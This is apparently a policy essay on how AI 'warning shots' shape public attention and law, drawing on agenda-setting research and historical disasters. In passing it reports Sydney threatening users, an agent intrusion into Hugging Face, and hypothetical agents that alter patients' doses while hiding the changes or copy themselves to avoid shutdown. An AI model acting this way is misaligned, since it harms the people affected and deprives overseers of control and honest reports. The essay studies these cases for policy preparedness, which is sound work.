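In early 2023 a Microsoft chatbot that called itself Sydney threatened some of its users. The writer Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, uses the case to argue that people won't recognise warning shots. Sydney's threats to kill people or report them to the police were funny because everyone knew it could do neither. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, treated the behaviour as a bug that was easy to patch. Users made jokes and songs about it, then got used to it.

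Gwern thinks this will happen again because an early failure is bound to look amateurish. He compares it to a small child who coldly threatens to kill an adult. Adults laugh because they know that nearly all children grow up to have ordinary morals, but nobody has a similar reason to be confident about AI systems.

He also says that people have to infer that an event was a "warning shot" and can't simply observe it. He uses the term only for events in which nobody gets hurt, since people would otherwise call them disasters. People can therefore disagree about whether a near miss was a narrow escape or proof that the danger was exaggerated. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot hasn't committed to treating any particular event as one.

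This is a good objection to vague promises but not to precise ones. If a minister says in March that she will order inspections when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers without being told to, and an agent does so in June, her opponents can still argue about the inspections, but it will be harder for her to claim that nothing important happened.

The Hugging Face break-in also counts against Gwern's prediction that early failures will look adorable, since few people would see an intrusion into a major AI platform that way. People could still treat such a failure as a bug, though, and retraining a model is a weak substitute for finding out why it misbehaved. The companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts this with NASA's response to the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause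 to particular wires near a leaking coolant line, and they changed the design. AI developers can't yet trace a model's decisions to their causes in this way, so they may be unable to show whether a patch has removed the problem or hidden it.

### How people get used to incidents

The "frog boiling" that MIRI describes can happen with serious incidents too. Suppose a country records two break-ins by AI agents in one month, then three a month the next year and five a month the year after. The first break-in leads the evening news. By the third year, a break-in would have to be more unusual to get coverage, even though break-ins have become more than twice as frequent.

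Engineers call it "normalisation of deviance" when people cross a safety limit, see no harm and start treating the breach as normal. Gwern points out that investigations of major accidents keep finding that people ignored warnings because nothing bad had followed earlier breaches and they had an incentive to carry on.

Climate research offers some evidence on why gradual change fails to alarm people. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues cite a survey in which many Floridians failed to detect five-year rises in temperature. They then tested whether the form of the data affects the perceived impact of climate change.

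Researchers told 799 Americans about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The graphs were made in pairs so that the trend over time was equally strong in both. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake data rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, against 6.6 for people who saw temperatures. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a difference of 0.40 standard deviations between the two averages (Cohen's d, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings followed a normal curve, the average person in the lake group would have given a higher rating than about 66% of the temperature group.

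The researchers ran a second experiment, with 398 people, to find the reason. They asked participants whether the data contained a point at which the pattern clearly changed. Both kinds of data had changed at a constant rate, but 73% of the people who saw the lake data thought they could see such a point, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who thought they saw a sudden change also rated the effect of climate change higher, at 7.65 compared with 6.7.

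Liu and colleagues explain the illusion with a statistical model that looks for the year in which a pattern changed. By Bayes' rule,

P(change in year i | data) ∝ P(data | change in year i) × P(change in year i).

The model starts by treating every year as equally likely to be when the change happened, then calculates how well a change in that year would explain the data. Temperatures vary a lot from one winter to the next, so ordinary variation can account for a slow rise. But a lake either freezes or doesn't. When winters with ice give way to winters without it over a few decades, a sudden change in the rate of freezing explains the record quite well, and the model's estimates cluster around particular years. People may mistake a gradual trend for a sudden change because that is a reasonable inference from yes-or-no data.

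The effect also appeared with records from five real lakes, where the averages were 7.76 and 6.71. Part of it may come from emotion, since reading about a lost skating season is sadder than reading a temperature. Replacing "froze" with an unemotional label about temperature made a difference only when the trend was hard to see.

The experiments didn't test habituation itself. Participants saw eighty years of data in one sitting, whereas people live through AI incidents one at a time, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether yes-or-no data would slow habituation. The experiments also concerned lakes, so it is a guess, though a reasonable one, that the public would notice "an agent broke into a hospital this year, which had never happened before" more readily than a severity index that rose from 41 to 44. A government should choose such thresholds before the incidents happen and report on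 them even when they haven't been crossed. If it picks them afterwards to make a slow trend look like a sudden crisis, it will struggle to be believed later.

### Would a disaster change sceptics' minds?

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, while the concerned group were all experts in relevant fields. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in a peer-reviewed journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

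The sceptics also considered what they would believe after a series of escalating AI harms that ended with 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage. Their estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.25%, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a disaster will settle the argument.

By Bayes' rule, the sceptics' answers imply that such harms would be two and a half times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as they are overall. The sceptics evidently thought that the harms could easily happen in a world that then coped with them, which makes the result less strange than it looks. Perhaps they expected a strong public reaction that would make AI safer.

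A test result would change the sceptics' estimate more. If evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down, the estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.0%. That is still low, but it is a tenfold increase from a finding that involves no deaths. It suggests that evidence about the specific point in dispute can matter more than the number of victims.

The figures are very rough because they come from only 11 sceptics, and people often predict their own reactions badly. The study is also old by AI standards. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to the institute's earlier and larger tournament found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that had since happened. Underestimating the speed of progress doesn't necessarily mean underestimating the risk of extinction,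 but the sceptics of 2023 might well give different starting estimates now. Surveying them again after the incidents of 2026 would be cheap.

A government also doesn't need to persuade sceptics of the extinction risk. Someone who still thinks extinction is very unlikely after 100,000 deaths can vote for strict regulation because of those deaths.

### Two disruptions with unclear causes

Cyberattacks hit the control equipment of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026. A pump stopped at the treatment plant in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, and the city asked residents to save water. Plymouth lost communications with two water towers but kept operating by hand, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reported that the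 FBI had confirmed similar attacks in at least seven states. Braham restored its water within a couple of hours.

Experts and federal officials suspected Iran, but the US government hadn't officially named an attacker by 12 August. Eight days later, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water* (Jones, 2026) still described Iran-linked groups only as suspects. Neither account identifies a role for AI. Support was already growing for stricter oversight of water companies and more money for them, so people could agree on part of the response without knowing who had attacked or with what tools. But they could not treat the attack as a warning about AI, because nobody had shown that AI was involved.

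Many people made the opposite mistake after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the United States for about four hours on Friday 13 November. Airlines cancelled more than 9,000 flights. Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* describes how speculation soon centred on the agency's new AI tools for air traffic control. The homeland security secretary wouldn't rule out a cyberattack. Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase had outages at around the same time, which made a common cause seem more likely.

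The FAA traced its failure to a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, which flooded an old network with messages and disrupted radar and communications at 17 control centres. WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* reports that the head of the agency gave his first detailed explanation only on 1 December, 18 days later. He blamed an installation on a faulty fibre-optic line. The transport secretary blamed the way the contractor, L3Harris, had configured the router, and L3Harris blamed two incompatible types of router. AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* adds that L3Harris still hadn't given the department its logs from the outage. All three explanations were mundane, but because they differed, it was easier for people to keep believing something else.

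Microsoft said that its outage came from an earlier network upgrade and had nothing to do with AI or a cyberattack. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. Mother Jones reports that officials publicly tied only one recent outage to AI, in an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. The agency was installing patches for a vulnerability found with a lot of help from AI. Senator Mark Warner suggested that patching could explain the other outages too, because AI finds weaknesses so quickly that organisations must patch everything at once, and old systems break under the strain. AI could plausibly cause outages this way without attacking anything, but that doesn't fit the FAA's account, in which technicians were modernising a network rather than fixing a newly found flaw.

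A similar scare occurred in 2023, when the FAA's system for warning pilots of hazards failed and people feared a cyberattack. The agency later found that contract workers had deleted important files (Texas Public Radio, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026). By 2026, many people also saw AI as a likely cause of such failures.

This complicates Elmore's expectation that people will miss the role of AI. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the truth, most people have lost interest. In November people were, if anything, too ready to blame AI. That readiness could help people notice a real warning, but if officials blame AI for a broken router and then have to withdraw the claim, fewer people will believe them when an agent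 really is responsible.

Moira Bergin, who works for the Democrats on a House cybersecurity subcommittee, said people had slept in airports for a weekend and members of Congress wanted to fix the problem "whatever the cause", according to MeriTalk. The transport secretary nearly doubled his request for new air traffic control systems to $50 billion. The money might prevent another router failure, but it would do little about AI agents.

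### Relying on disasters

Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to counting on warning shots. She thinks it is callous to hope for a disaster that one is supposed to be preventing. She also thinks it is bad strategy, because she argues that an event changes minds only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. ChatGPT, her own example, alarmed her because she had studied linguistics and computer science and already knew how hard people had expected conversation to be for a machine.

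In Elmore's view, campaigners who wait for a disaster to persuade the public are skipping the work that would make it persuasive. She seems right, and the November outages give her some support. People were frightened, but they had no shared understanding of what AI might have done or which remedy would follow.

People can prepare for a disaster without hoping for one, and they still need to try to prevent it. Some of Elmore's readers suggested keeping finished proposals in reserve and getting to know the relevant officials before a crisis. She agreed and saw no conflict with her argument.

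A more practical risk is that a ministry with a long response plan will feel safe and put off prevention. It could reduce this risk by preparing measures that are also useful before an incident, such as compulsory reporting and a staff of engineers who can inspect AI systems. These would also help if Kokotajlo is right that the most dangerous systems give no warning. Governments have acted on a danger they had never seen before, when they took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one.

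## Why does a visible incident make money and laws easier to obtain?

A visible incident makes money and laws easier to obtain because politicians have to respond to it and doing nothing looks risky for them. But they still need a proposal to pass. When flights stopped across the United States in November 2026, the transport secretary already had a request for new air traffic control systems, so he could ask for nearly twice as much money. An official who wanted to use the same incident to regulate AI agents would have needed an equally developed plan.

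### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known explanation of such moments in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government. He thought that problems, proposals and politics develop separately, like three streams, and that a large change becomes possible only when they meet. As Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), Kingdon rejected the idea that policymaking follows a fixed order, in which officials notice a problem, civil servants work out the options and a minister picks the best one.

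The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials believe they should do something about. There are always far more of these than anyone has time for. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists are working on. The politics stream covers elections, the public mood, the balance between parties and pressure from interest groups. Kingdon called the short period when all three come together a "policy window" and the people who use it to promote their proposals "policy entrepreneurs".

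An incident changes the problem stream at once, because officials who had never thought about AI agents now get questions about them. It may also change the politics stream, if voters are angry enough or a party sees an advantage in acting. But a government elected on a promise of less regulation will still be in office after the incident.

The policy stream moves much more slowly. The University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making* quotes Kingdon's description of a "policy primeval soup", in which specialists try out ideas over lunch, in papers and at hearings, then revise them and try again. This can take years. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, a proposal survives if it looks workable, fits the specialists' values, has a tolerable cost and seems acceptable to the public and elected politicians. Few proposals could meet all these conditions in the three weeks after a disaster.

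People can sometimes write a good law after an incident, since some ideas catch on quickly, but attention often moves on before anyone starting from scratch has finished. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention may last only if policymakers know that a solution exists. A finished proposal could therefore help to hold policymakers' attention as well as give them something to pass.

### One incident, with and without a draft

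Suppose a national pharmacy chain uses an AI agent to handle repeat prescriptions. Pharmacists discover that the agent has changed the doses of 6,000 patients and hidden the changes from staff. Fourteen patients die. Hospitals, care homes and prisons use agents built on the same model.

In the first version of the story, nobody has drafted anything. The health minister promises that this will never happen again and asks her officials for options. They need three weeks to agree on what counts as an AI agent. The finance ministry asks what inspections would cost, and nobody can say. In May, floods push the incident off the front pages, and the minister announces compensation for the families and an independent review. Fourteen months later, the review team delivers its findings to a different minister.

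In the second version, four officials and a patient-safety charity had written a twelve-page bill two years earlier. It would make companies report serious agent failures within a day and let a regulator suspend an agent in an essential service. Hospitals had complained that the first draft could shut down their staff rotas, so the officials narrowed it. The finance ministry had calculated that the bill would cost $30 million a year. An opposition member had introduced it, and parliament had voted it down. On that Monday in March, that member phones the minister. By Thursday the government has adopted the bill, and parliament passes it in May, a week before the floods.

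The deaths and the public anger are the same in both versions, and only the policy stream differs. The draft bill could still have failed. A prime minister who had just persuaded the AI developer to build a data centre might have blocked the bill. Investigators might also have found that a careless manager had told the agent to cut costs, and the bill would then have dealt with only part of the problem.

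Some researchers now divide the policy window in two. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a model in which an "agenda window" produces a proposal and a later "decision window" determines whether politicians adopt it. In a 2024 revision of that model, the agenda window produces only a commitment to act. In the first version, the health minister made such a commitment, but she still needed to settle the details and find a majority when there was less pressure to act.

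### Which events focus attention

The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls the events that set off this process focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, and they do harm or reveal that greater harm is possible. The harm falls mainly on one place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time. A near miss can qualify, but only if the public hears about it. The false intelligence report that nearly led US troops to board a Chinese ship in 2026 stayed secret for months, which gave officials time to deal with it privately.

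Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He used news coverage and testimony to Congress to trace how much attention each kind of disaster received and what people discussed afterwards. After hurricanes, Congress talked mostly about relief, and few organised groups were pressing for measures to reduce damage from the next storm. Engineers and seismologists had been working on earthquake safety for years, and they used each new earthquake to promote it. Oil spills produced obvious damage and an obvious culprit, which helped environmental groups.

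Organised groups also responded to nuclear accidents, but they were on opposite sides. After Three Mile Island, opponents of nuclear power saw proof that the plants were dangerous, while supporters pointed out that the reactor's containment had worked. AI seems closer to nuclear power than to hurricanes, because some organised groups already want to slow it down and others want to speed it up. Each would have an interpretation ready within hours of an incident.

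Birkland's comparison shows that a disaster doesn't automatically open a policy window. Signé concludes from this research that a disaster's effect depends on whether the public already cared about the subject, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to act. Kingdon similarly thought that a big event might not hold attention unless it reinforced concern about a problem "already in the back of people's minds".

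### Attention fades but rules can last

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and falls, a pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. At first, only specialists worry about the problem. Then an event alarms the public, and people feel confident that the country can solve the problem if it tries. Next, they discover what a solution would cost and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest declines, and the problem then gets only occasional attention for a long time.

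Boredom is only part of this explanation, because people can also lose enthusiasm when they learn a measure's drawbacks. In the pharmacy case, people might support inspections in March and change their minds in June, when they learn that prescriptions will take two days longer. A minister who announces the delay in March may get a slightly weaker bill, but her opponents will have less to reveal later. The cycle may also be faster now than in Downs's time. Signé cites research suggesting that social media speeds up attention cycles and shortens attention spans.

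Downs also noticed that the agencies and programmes governments create when public concern is highest often outlast that concern. In 1993, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained this more fully. They asked why most policy barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium.

One explanation is that an incident can break a "policy monopoly", in which a small group of officials, companies and experts controls a subject because everyone else accepts their description of it and their right to decide. Suppose that a technology ministry and five companies have always treated AI as a matter of economic growth. Bills about AI go to the industry committee, whose members mostly want more investment. After pharmacy deaths involving AI prescribing agents, the health committee demands a hearing, patients sue, and the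 medical regulator claims authority over the agents. People who previously had no say now have one, and they describe the subject differently. The resulting change can be much larger than the incident alone would explain.

Later work found the same pattern in US budget figures. Year-to-year changes included far more tiny changes, more enormous ones and fewer moderate ones than a bell curve, which is what many small independent steps would produce. Politicians can attend to only a few subjects at once, so most budgets stay close to last year's while pressure for change builds up.

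The long quiet period after the change matters as much to a government as the change itself. Whatever parliament passes in May, including its mistakes, could stay in place for decades because nobody has the time or votes to reopen it.

### How an incident changes politicians' incentives

Before an incident, a minister who blocks an AI bill faces almost no political risk, because nobody can point to a person who died as a result of her decision. After an incident that kills fourteen people, journalists will look for everyone who received a warning, and a letter she ignored last year could end her career. She may support a bill simply to protect herself.

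A visible incident makes it harder for opponents of new rules to delay, which is their easiest option. In quiet times, they can ask for another consultation and wait, without having to defend the current rules. When victims' families are giving interviews outside parliament, asking for more evidence sounds much worse, so opponents have to offer something, often a voluntary standard or a narrower bill.

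Chatham House, a policy institute in London, similarly argues in its work on AI crises that focusing events change how political leaders weigh benefits and drawbacks, and create enough urgency to overcome vetoes. Authority also tends to concentrate temporarily in a few officials or experts, who can act quickly if others accept their right to act. But the opportunity closes as interest groups recover.

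AI companies will be well prepared to influence policy after an incident. Signé describes work by Khanal and colleagues (2025), who call large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs". These companies can draw attention to the problems they prefer to discuss, present their own products as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. A ministry that has not drafted its own proposal may therefore find that the only detailed one comes from the company whose product failed.

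Another advantage of spending over regulation is that people can see when it has helped them. A family that gets a compensation payment knows who sent it, but nobody knows whether an inspector of AI agents has saved their life.

### What American voters rewarded

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether voters treat spending on disaster relief differently from spending on disaster preparedness. It combined the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with data on federal spending and natural disasters in roughly 3,100 counties. Relief was money spent after a disaster, for example to compensate farmers for lost crops. Preparedness was money for measures such as flood protection and earthquake planning. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

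The analysis compared each county with itself over time and removed the effects of anything that influenced the whole country in a given election. It also controlled for disaster damage and for how the county had voted before. Past votes matter because counties that had supported the president's party received more relief.

Voters rewarded relief. If relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in that county. Healy and Malhotra measured spending on a logarithmic scale, so the calculation is:

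0.454 × [ln(10 + 1) − ln(1 + 1)] ≈ 0.77

One extra vote cost an estimated $27,000 in relief. The figure for preparedness that corresponds to relief's 0.454 was −0.136, with a standard error of 0.104 and a 95% confidence interval of about −0.34 to 0.07. Even the top of that interval is far below 0.454, so noisy data probably don't explain why preparedness earned no votes.

Preparedness spending was nevertheless a very good investment. A 1% increase over two election cycles reduced damage in the following cycle by an estimated 0.105%. Average damage was $47.0 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million. The increase cost about $6.7 million, so each extra dollar prevented roughly $7.37 of damage. When Healy and Malhotra included savings in later cycles, the total rose to about $15 per dollar. They assumed a 4% interest rate and that preparedness projects lose 6% of their effectiveness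 each year.

The $15 is an average for past projects. According to the study, a government that has already funded its most urgent projects should expect less from the next one. The figure also comes from floods and storms, which have decades of damage records. Nobody has comparable records for AI incidents, so a finance ministry shouldn't use $15 as the expected return on inspecting AI agents.

Voters rewarded relief payments to individuals but gave no detectable credit for collective relief, such as grants to clear debris. They also don't seem to have been reacting only to last-minute spending, because spending in the final year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years. Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic because voters reward spending only after the harm has happened. We can't really tell from the study whether voters would reward preparedness money paid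 directly to households, since only 0.4% of preparedness spending was paid that way.

Later research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) is more encouraging. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's summary of it, concludes that voters are more interested in preparedness funding than people had thought, and that legislators fail to make use of this. This may be compatible with the earlier finding, since someone can approve of a flood barrier when asked about it and still choose a president for other reasons.

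### Asking for money before and after an incident

A ministry that wants $30 million for AI inspectors in a year without an incident shouldn't promise the government any votes for it. The request is more likely to succeed if it is small enough to need little public support, or if people can see what they get. Healy and Malhotra discuss Project Impact, a US programme that gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 percentage points higher in these communities' counties than elsewhere. Other differences between the counties could explain this, but it suggests that voters may notice preparedness work in their own town.

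After an incident, money for victims will be the easiest to get, so the ministry should ask for prevention money in the same bill. If it waits until the compensation passes, politicians will already have most of the credit they can expect. Prevention can also become popular for a while. In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, although many lived far from the levees that needed repair.

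Public interest in preventing another disaster doesn't last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two polls asked different questions, so the real fall was probably smaller, but still large. A ministry should therefore ask for several years of funding in a single request, while people still care.

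Paying disaster victims doesn't guarantee voters' gratitude. The US federal government paid more than $94.8 billion in relief after Hurricane Katrina, but the president's party still lost heavily in the 2006 and 2008 elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered the early coverage of the botched rescue effort. A government that handles the first week of an AI incident badly may be unable to repair its reputation with compensation.

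### One company's failure or a general problem

People can describe the pharmacy deaths as one company's failure or as a sign of what AI agents might do elsewhere, and the description affects the remedy. If the pharmacy chain was careless, the natural response is to fine it, dismiss the manager and fix the software. If the same thing could happen in any hospital or prison that uses the model, parliament has a reason to pass a law for all of them. Chatham House lists this framing among the main factors that determine whether a crisis leads to effective governance.

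The political scientist Shanto Iyengar tested the effect of such framing in experiments reported in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991). He showed people television news stories that were either "episodic", about a particular person or event, or "thematic", about wider conditions and trends. People who saw an episodic story about poverty were more likely to hold poor people responsible for being poor, while those who saw a thematic story were more likely to blame society or the government. The effect varied by issue.

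A story about one dead patient and her family will attract more attention than a chart of agent failures, but it may also lead viewers to blame one pharmacy, which is a problem for anyone who wants a general law. A minister could tell the family's story and say in the same speech how many hospitals use the same model.

Robert Entman, a communication scholar, compared American news coverage of a Soviet fighter shooting down a Korean airliner in 1983 and a US Navy ship shooting down an Iranian one in 1988. Both attacks killed more than 250 people, but journalists treated the Soviet attack as a moral outrage and the American one largely as a technical failure. Reporters might make the same distinction between disasters caused by foreign and domestic AI agents.

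Iyengar's and Entman's studies don't establish that the leading news media largely settle an event's frame within the first 48 to 72 hours, although some AI safety writers cite them for this claim. Iyengar's experiments show that a frame can affect what people think after watching a story, but not when public opinion across a country settles. Entman shows that coverage of similar events can differ greatly, but he didn't measure how long those differences took to become fixed.

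Other evidence is mixed on whether early impressions last. Katrina suggests that they can last for years. But after the US flight stoppage in November 2026, many people first suspected AI, and the official explanation was later a faulty router installation. Cairney and Zahariadis describe how, over five decades, people came to see tobacco as a public health epidemic as well as a popular product that brought in jobs and taxes. So a government should have its explanation ready early, but it shouldn't claim more than it knows in the first days for fear that waiting will be too late.

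A persuasive frame may still fail to interest lawmakers. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff, who found that public attention to AI on social media influenced the US Congress when people discussed AI's economic effects, but not when they discussed its ethics. A minister might therefore have more success telling legislators what the pharmacy failure cost the health service.

### The limits of the theory

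Kingdon's model explains past changes better than it predicts new ones. If parliament passes a law after a disaster, a researcher can say that the three streams met, and if it doesn't, that one was missing. No outcome could prove the model wrong unless someone has defined beforehand what a ready proposal or a favourable public mood looks like.

The multiple streams model is popular partly because it is flexible. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a review that found 311 substantial applications of it between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries. But Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars apply it superficially and don't connect its concepts to their results. Researchers have since proposed indicators for each stream, such as sudden changes in official statistics or the amount of organised opposition. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role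 of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, states the model's central claim cautiously, saying that change becomes "more likely" when a skilled policy entrepreneur brings the streams together in an open window. This is useful to someone deciding whether to write a draft, but a minister can't use it to work out whether her bill has a 20% or a 70% chance of passing.

The model also can't be used to judge whether a change is good. Kingdon observed that people often develop proposals for one purpose and then look for another problem to attach them to. An interior ministry that has wanted access to private messages for ten years could present its old bill after the pharmacy deaths, and parliament might pass it because it was ready. Healy and Malhotra suspect that the United States may have focused too much on airline security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because voters could see that kind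 of protection. Critics have time before an incident to ask whether a draft bill would prevent anything, but in the week after one, hardly anyone will want to hear that the popular bill is the wrong one.

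## What did earlier disasters lead governments to do?

After the disasters that people most often compare with an AI warning shot, governments usually agreed on a major law or treaty, sometimes within months. In nearly every case, someone had already prepared part of it. But the new measures didn't always address the danger that had frightened people, and those taken after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik sped up an arms race.

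| Event | Major law or treaty | Days between | Did a proposal exist beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide: public warning in Germany, 20 November 1961 | US drug amendments, 10 October 1962 | 324 | Yes, a Senate bill |
| Sputnik: launch, 4 October 1957 | US National Defense Education Act, 2 September 1958 | 333 | Yes, in outline |
| Three Mile Island: accident, 28 March 1979 | US law requiring emergency plans for reactors, 30 June 1980 | 460 | Partly, in a task force report |
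| Chernobyl: explosion, 26 April 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance, 26 September 1986 | 153 | Partly, as voluntary guidelines |
| Ozone hole: publication, 16 May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 16 September 1987 | 853 | Yes, with a framework treaty |
| COVID-19: international emergency declared, 30 January 2020 | First US emergency spending law, 6 March 2020 | 36 | No, but earlier outbreaks offered a model |
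| COVID-19: same date | WHO Pandemic Agreement, 20 May 2025 | 1,937 | No |

The number of days between a disaster and the law that followed depends on the starting date. Thalidomide reached the front page in the United States only on 15 July 1962, and the law followed 87 days later. After Sputnik, the law that created NASA came 298 days after the launch, before the education act. But the education act shows more clearly how people used the shock to pass an older idea.

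### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the manufacturer's safety evidence was too weak and refused to approve the drug.

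The manufacturer had meanwhile been giving samples to American doctors for research. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* reported in 1962 that 1,231 doctors had received them, compared with an earlier estimate of about 100. Nearly 20,000 patients received the drug, and the FDA eventually identified 17 American babies with birth defects linked to it.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of high prices. Drug companies, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed his 1961 bill, as FDA's historian explains in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. The White House didn't support it at first either. A few American reports about the birth defects appeared in spring 1962 but had little effect. In July, Kefauver's staff gave the story of Kelsey's refusal to the Washington Post. Both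 houses of Congress passed a revised bill unanimously on 2 October, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

Kefauver's three-year investigation produced the bill and many of the arguments for it, although Time's *New Drug Law* credited the national shock, rather than the investigation, with getting the law passed. His staff also made a foreign disaster that had been public for months into a domestic issue, by showing Americans how close they had come to it.

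Before the bill passed, Kefauver's price controls were dropped and the FDA added provisions designed to prevent another thalidomide disaster. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also had to get patients' consent before most experiments and wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling a drug. Previously, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened.

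The law's best-known part, the requirement to prove that a drug is effective, would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because thalidomide worked well as a sedative. The older safety law had already allowed Kelsey to block it. The tighter supervision of trials addressed the American problem much better, since the drug had reached American patients through trials.

The law did deal with a real problem, since experts who reviewed the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 found about a third of them ineffective, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. Approvals of new single drugs also fell, from an average of 46.2 a year before the amendments to 15.7 in the following decade, as Tantibanchachai reports. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, but others might have helped people, and we can't tell how many from the averages. *Path dependency and the rescuing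 of the biomedical research enterprise* also criticises the law for entrenching animal tests. Thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects when given to pregnant rats or mice, so tests on them could have missed the danger.

American drug law had changed this way once before. Bills to replace a weak 1906 law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1937 an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress passed the law that Kelsey later used.

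### Sputnik sped up a race

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Politicians and newspapers told Americans that their country was falling behind, and many people feared that a rocket able to launch a satellite could also deliver a nuclear warhead.

Stewart McClure, the clerk of the Senate committee responsible for education, saw an opportunity to win federal money for schools. The Senate had passed many bills to provide it, but they had all died in the House of Representatives, where opponents raised fears about communism, racial integration and religious schools. In the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), McClure recalls sending his chairman a memo that presented school aid as a response to the Soviet challenge. His colleagues collected proposals from scientists, engineers and language teachers, and had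 a bill by January. McClure named it the National Defense Education Act, a title he thought was horrible but effective.

President Eisenhower's administration had its own plan. His education secretary later said they had decided before Sputnik's launch to concentrate on mathematics and science, according to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of a book on Eisenhower.

The final National Defense Education Act required people who received its money to swear a loyalty oath. A Republican aide had suggested the oath at the end of a long committee session, and the chairman accepted it because he expected to remove it later, but the House liked it and it stayed. Several leading universities then refused to take part, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *National Defense Education Act Includes Loyalty Oath*. When a law is written in a hurry, a clause that hardly anyone discussed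 may cause the most trouble.

The effect on weapons was more worrying. Eisenhower's government had treated its satellite as a scientific project and said it had never been in a race. By January 1958 Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, was describing an "urgent race" to control space. A committee that Eisenhower had asked to study bomb shelters went beyond its task and recommended increasing the first planned batch of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. The committee's most important measures would have cost an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year. The report leaked, and the Washington Post published its alarming conclusions in December 1957.

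Eisenhower had good reason to think the alarm exaggerated. Photographs from U-2 spy planes showed that the Soviet Union was still testing its long-range missiles and hadn't prepared to deploy them. He couldn't disclose this without revealing the flights, and under pressure he let the defence budget rise by about $2 billion. The Soviet Union didn't have the large lead in long-range missiles that critics described. *Sputnik and the Race for Space* puts its lead at no more than a few months, while American Heritage says the United States was ahead.

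A warning shot from AI could have a similar effect if it looked like a rival's success. If a foreign AI model broke into a country's military network, some people would conclude that such models are too dangerous to build, but others would want a better one as soon as possible. A government with secret evidence that the rival is not far ahead should decide in advance how much of that evidence it could make public.

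It is hard to say whether the response to Sputnik reduced the risk. The education act paid for science and language teaching that many people valued for its own sake. The extra weapons spending was a response to a danger that was much smaller than it looked.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

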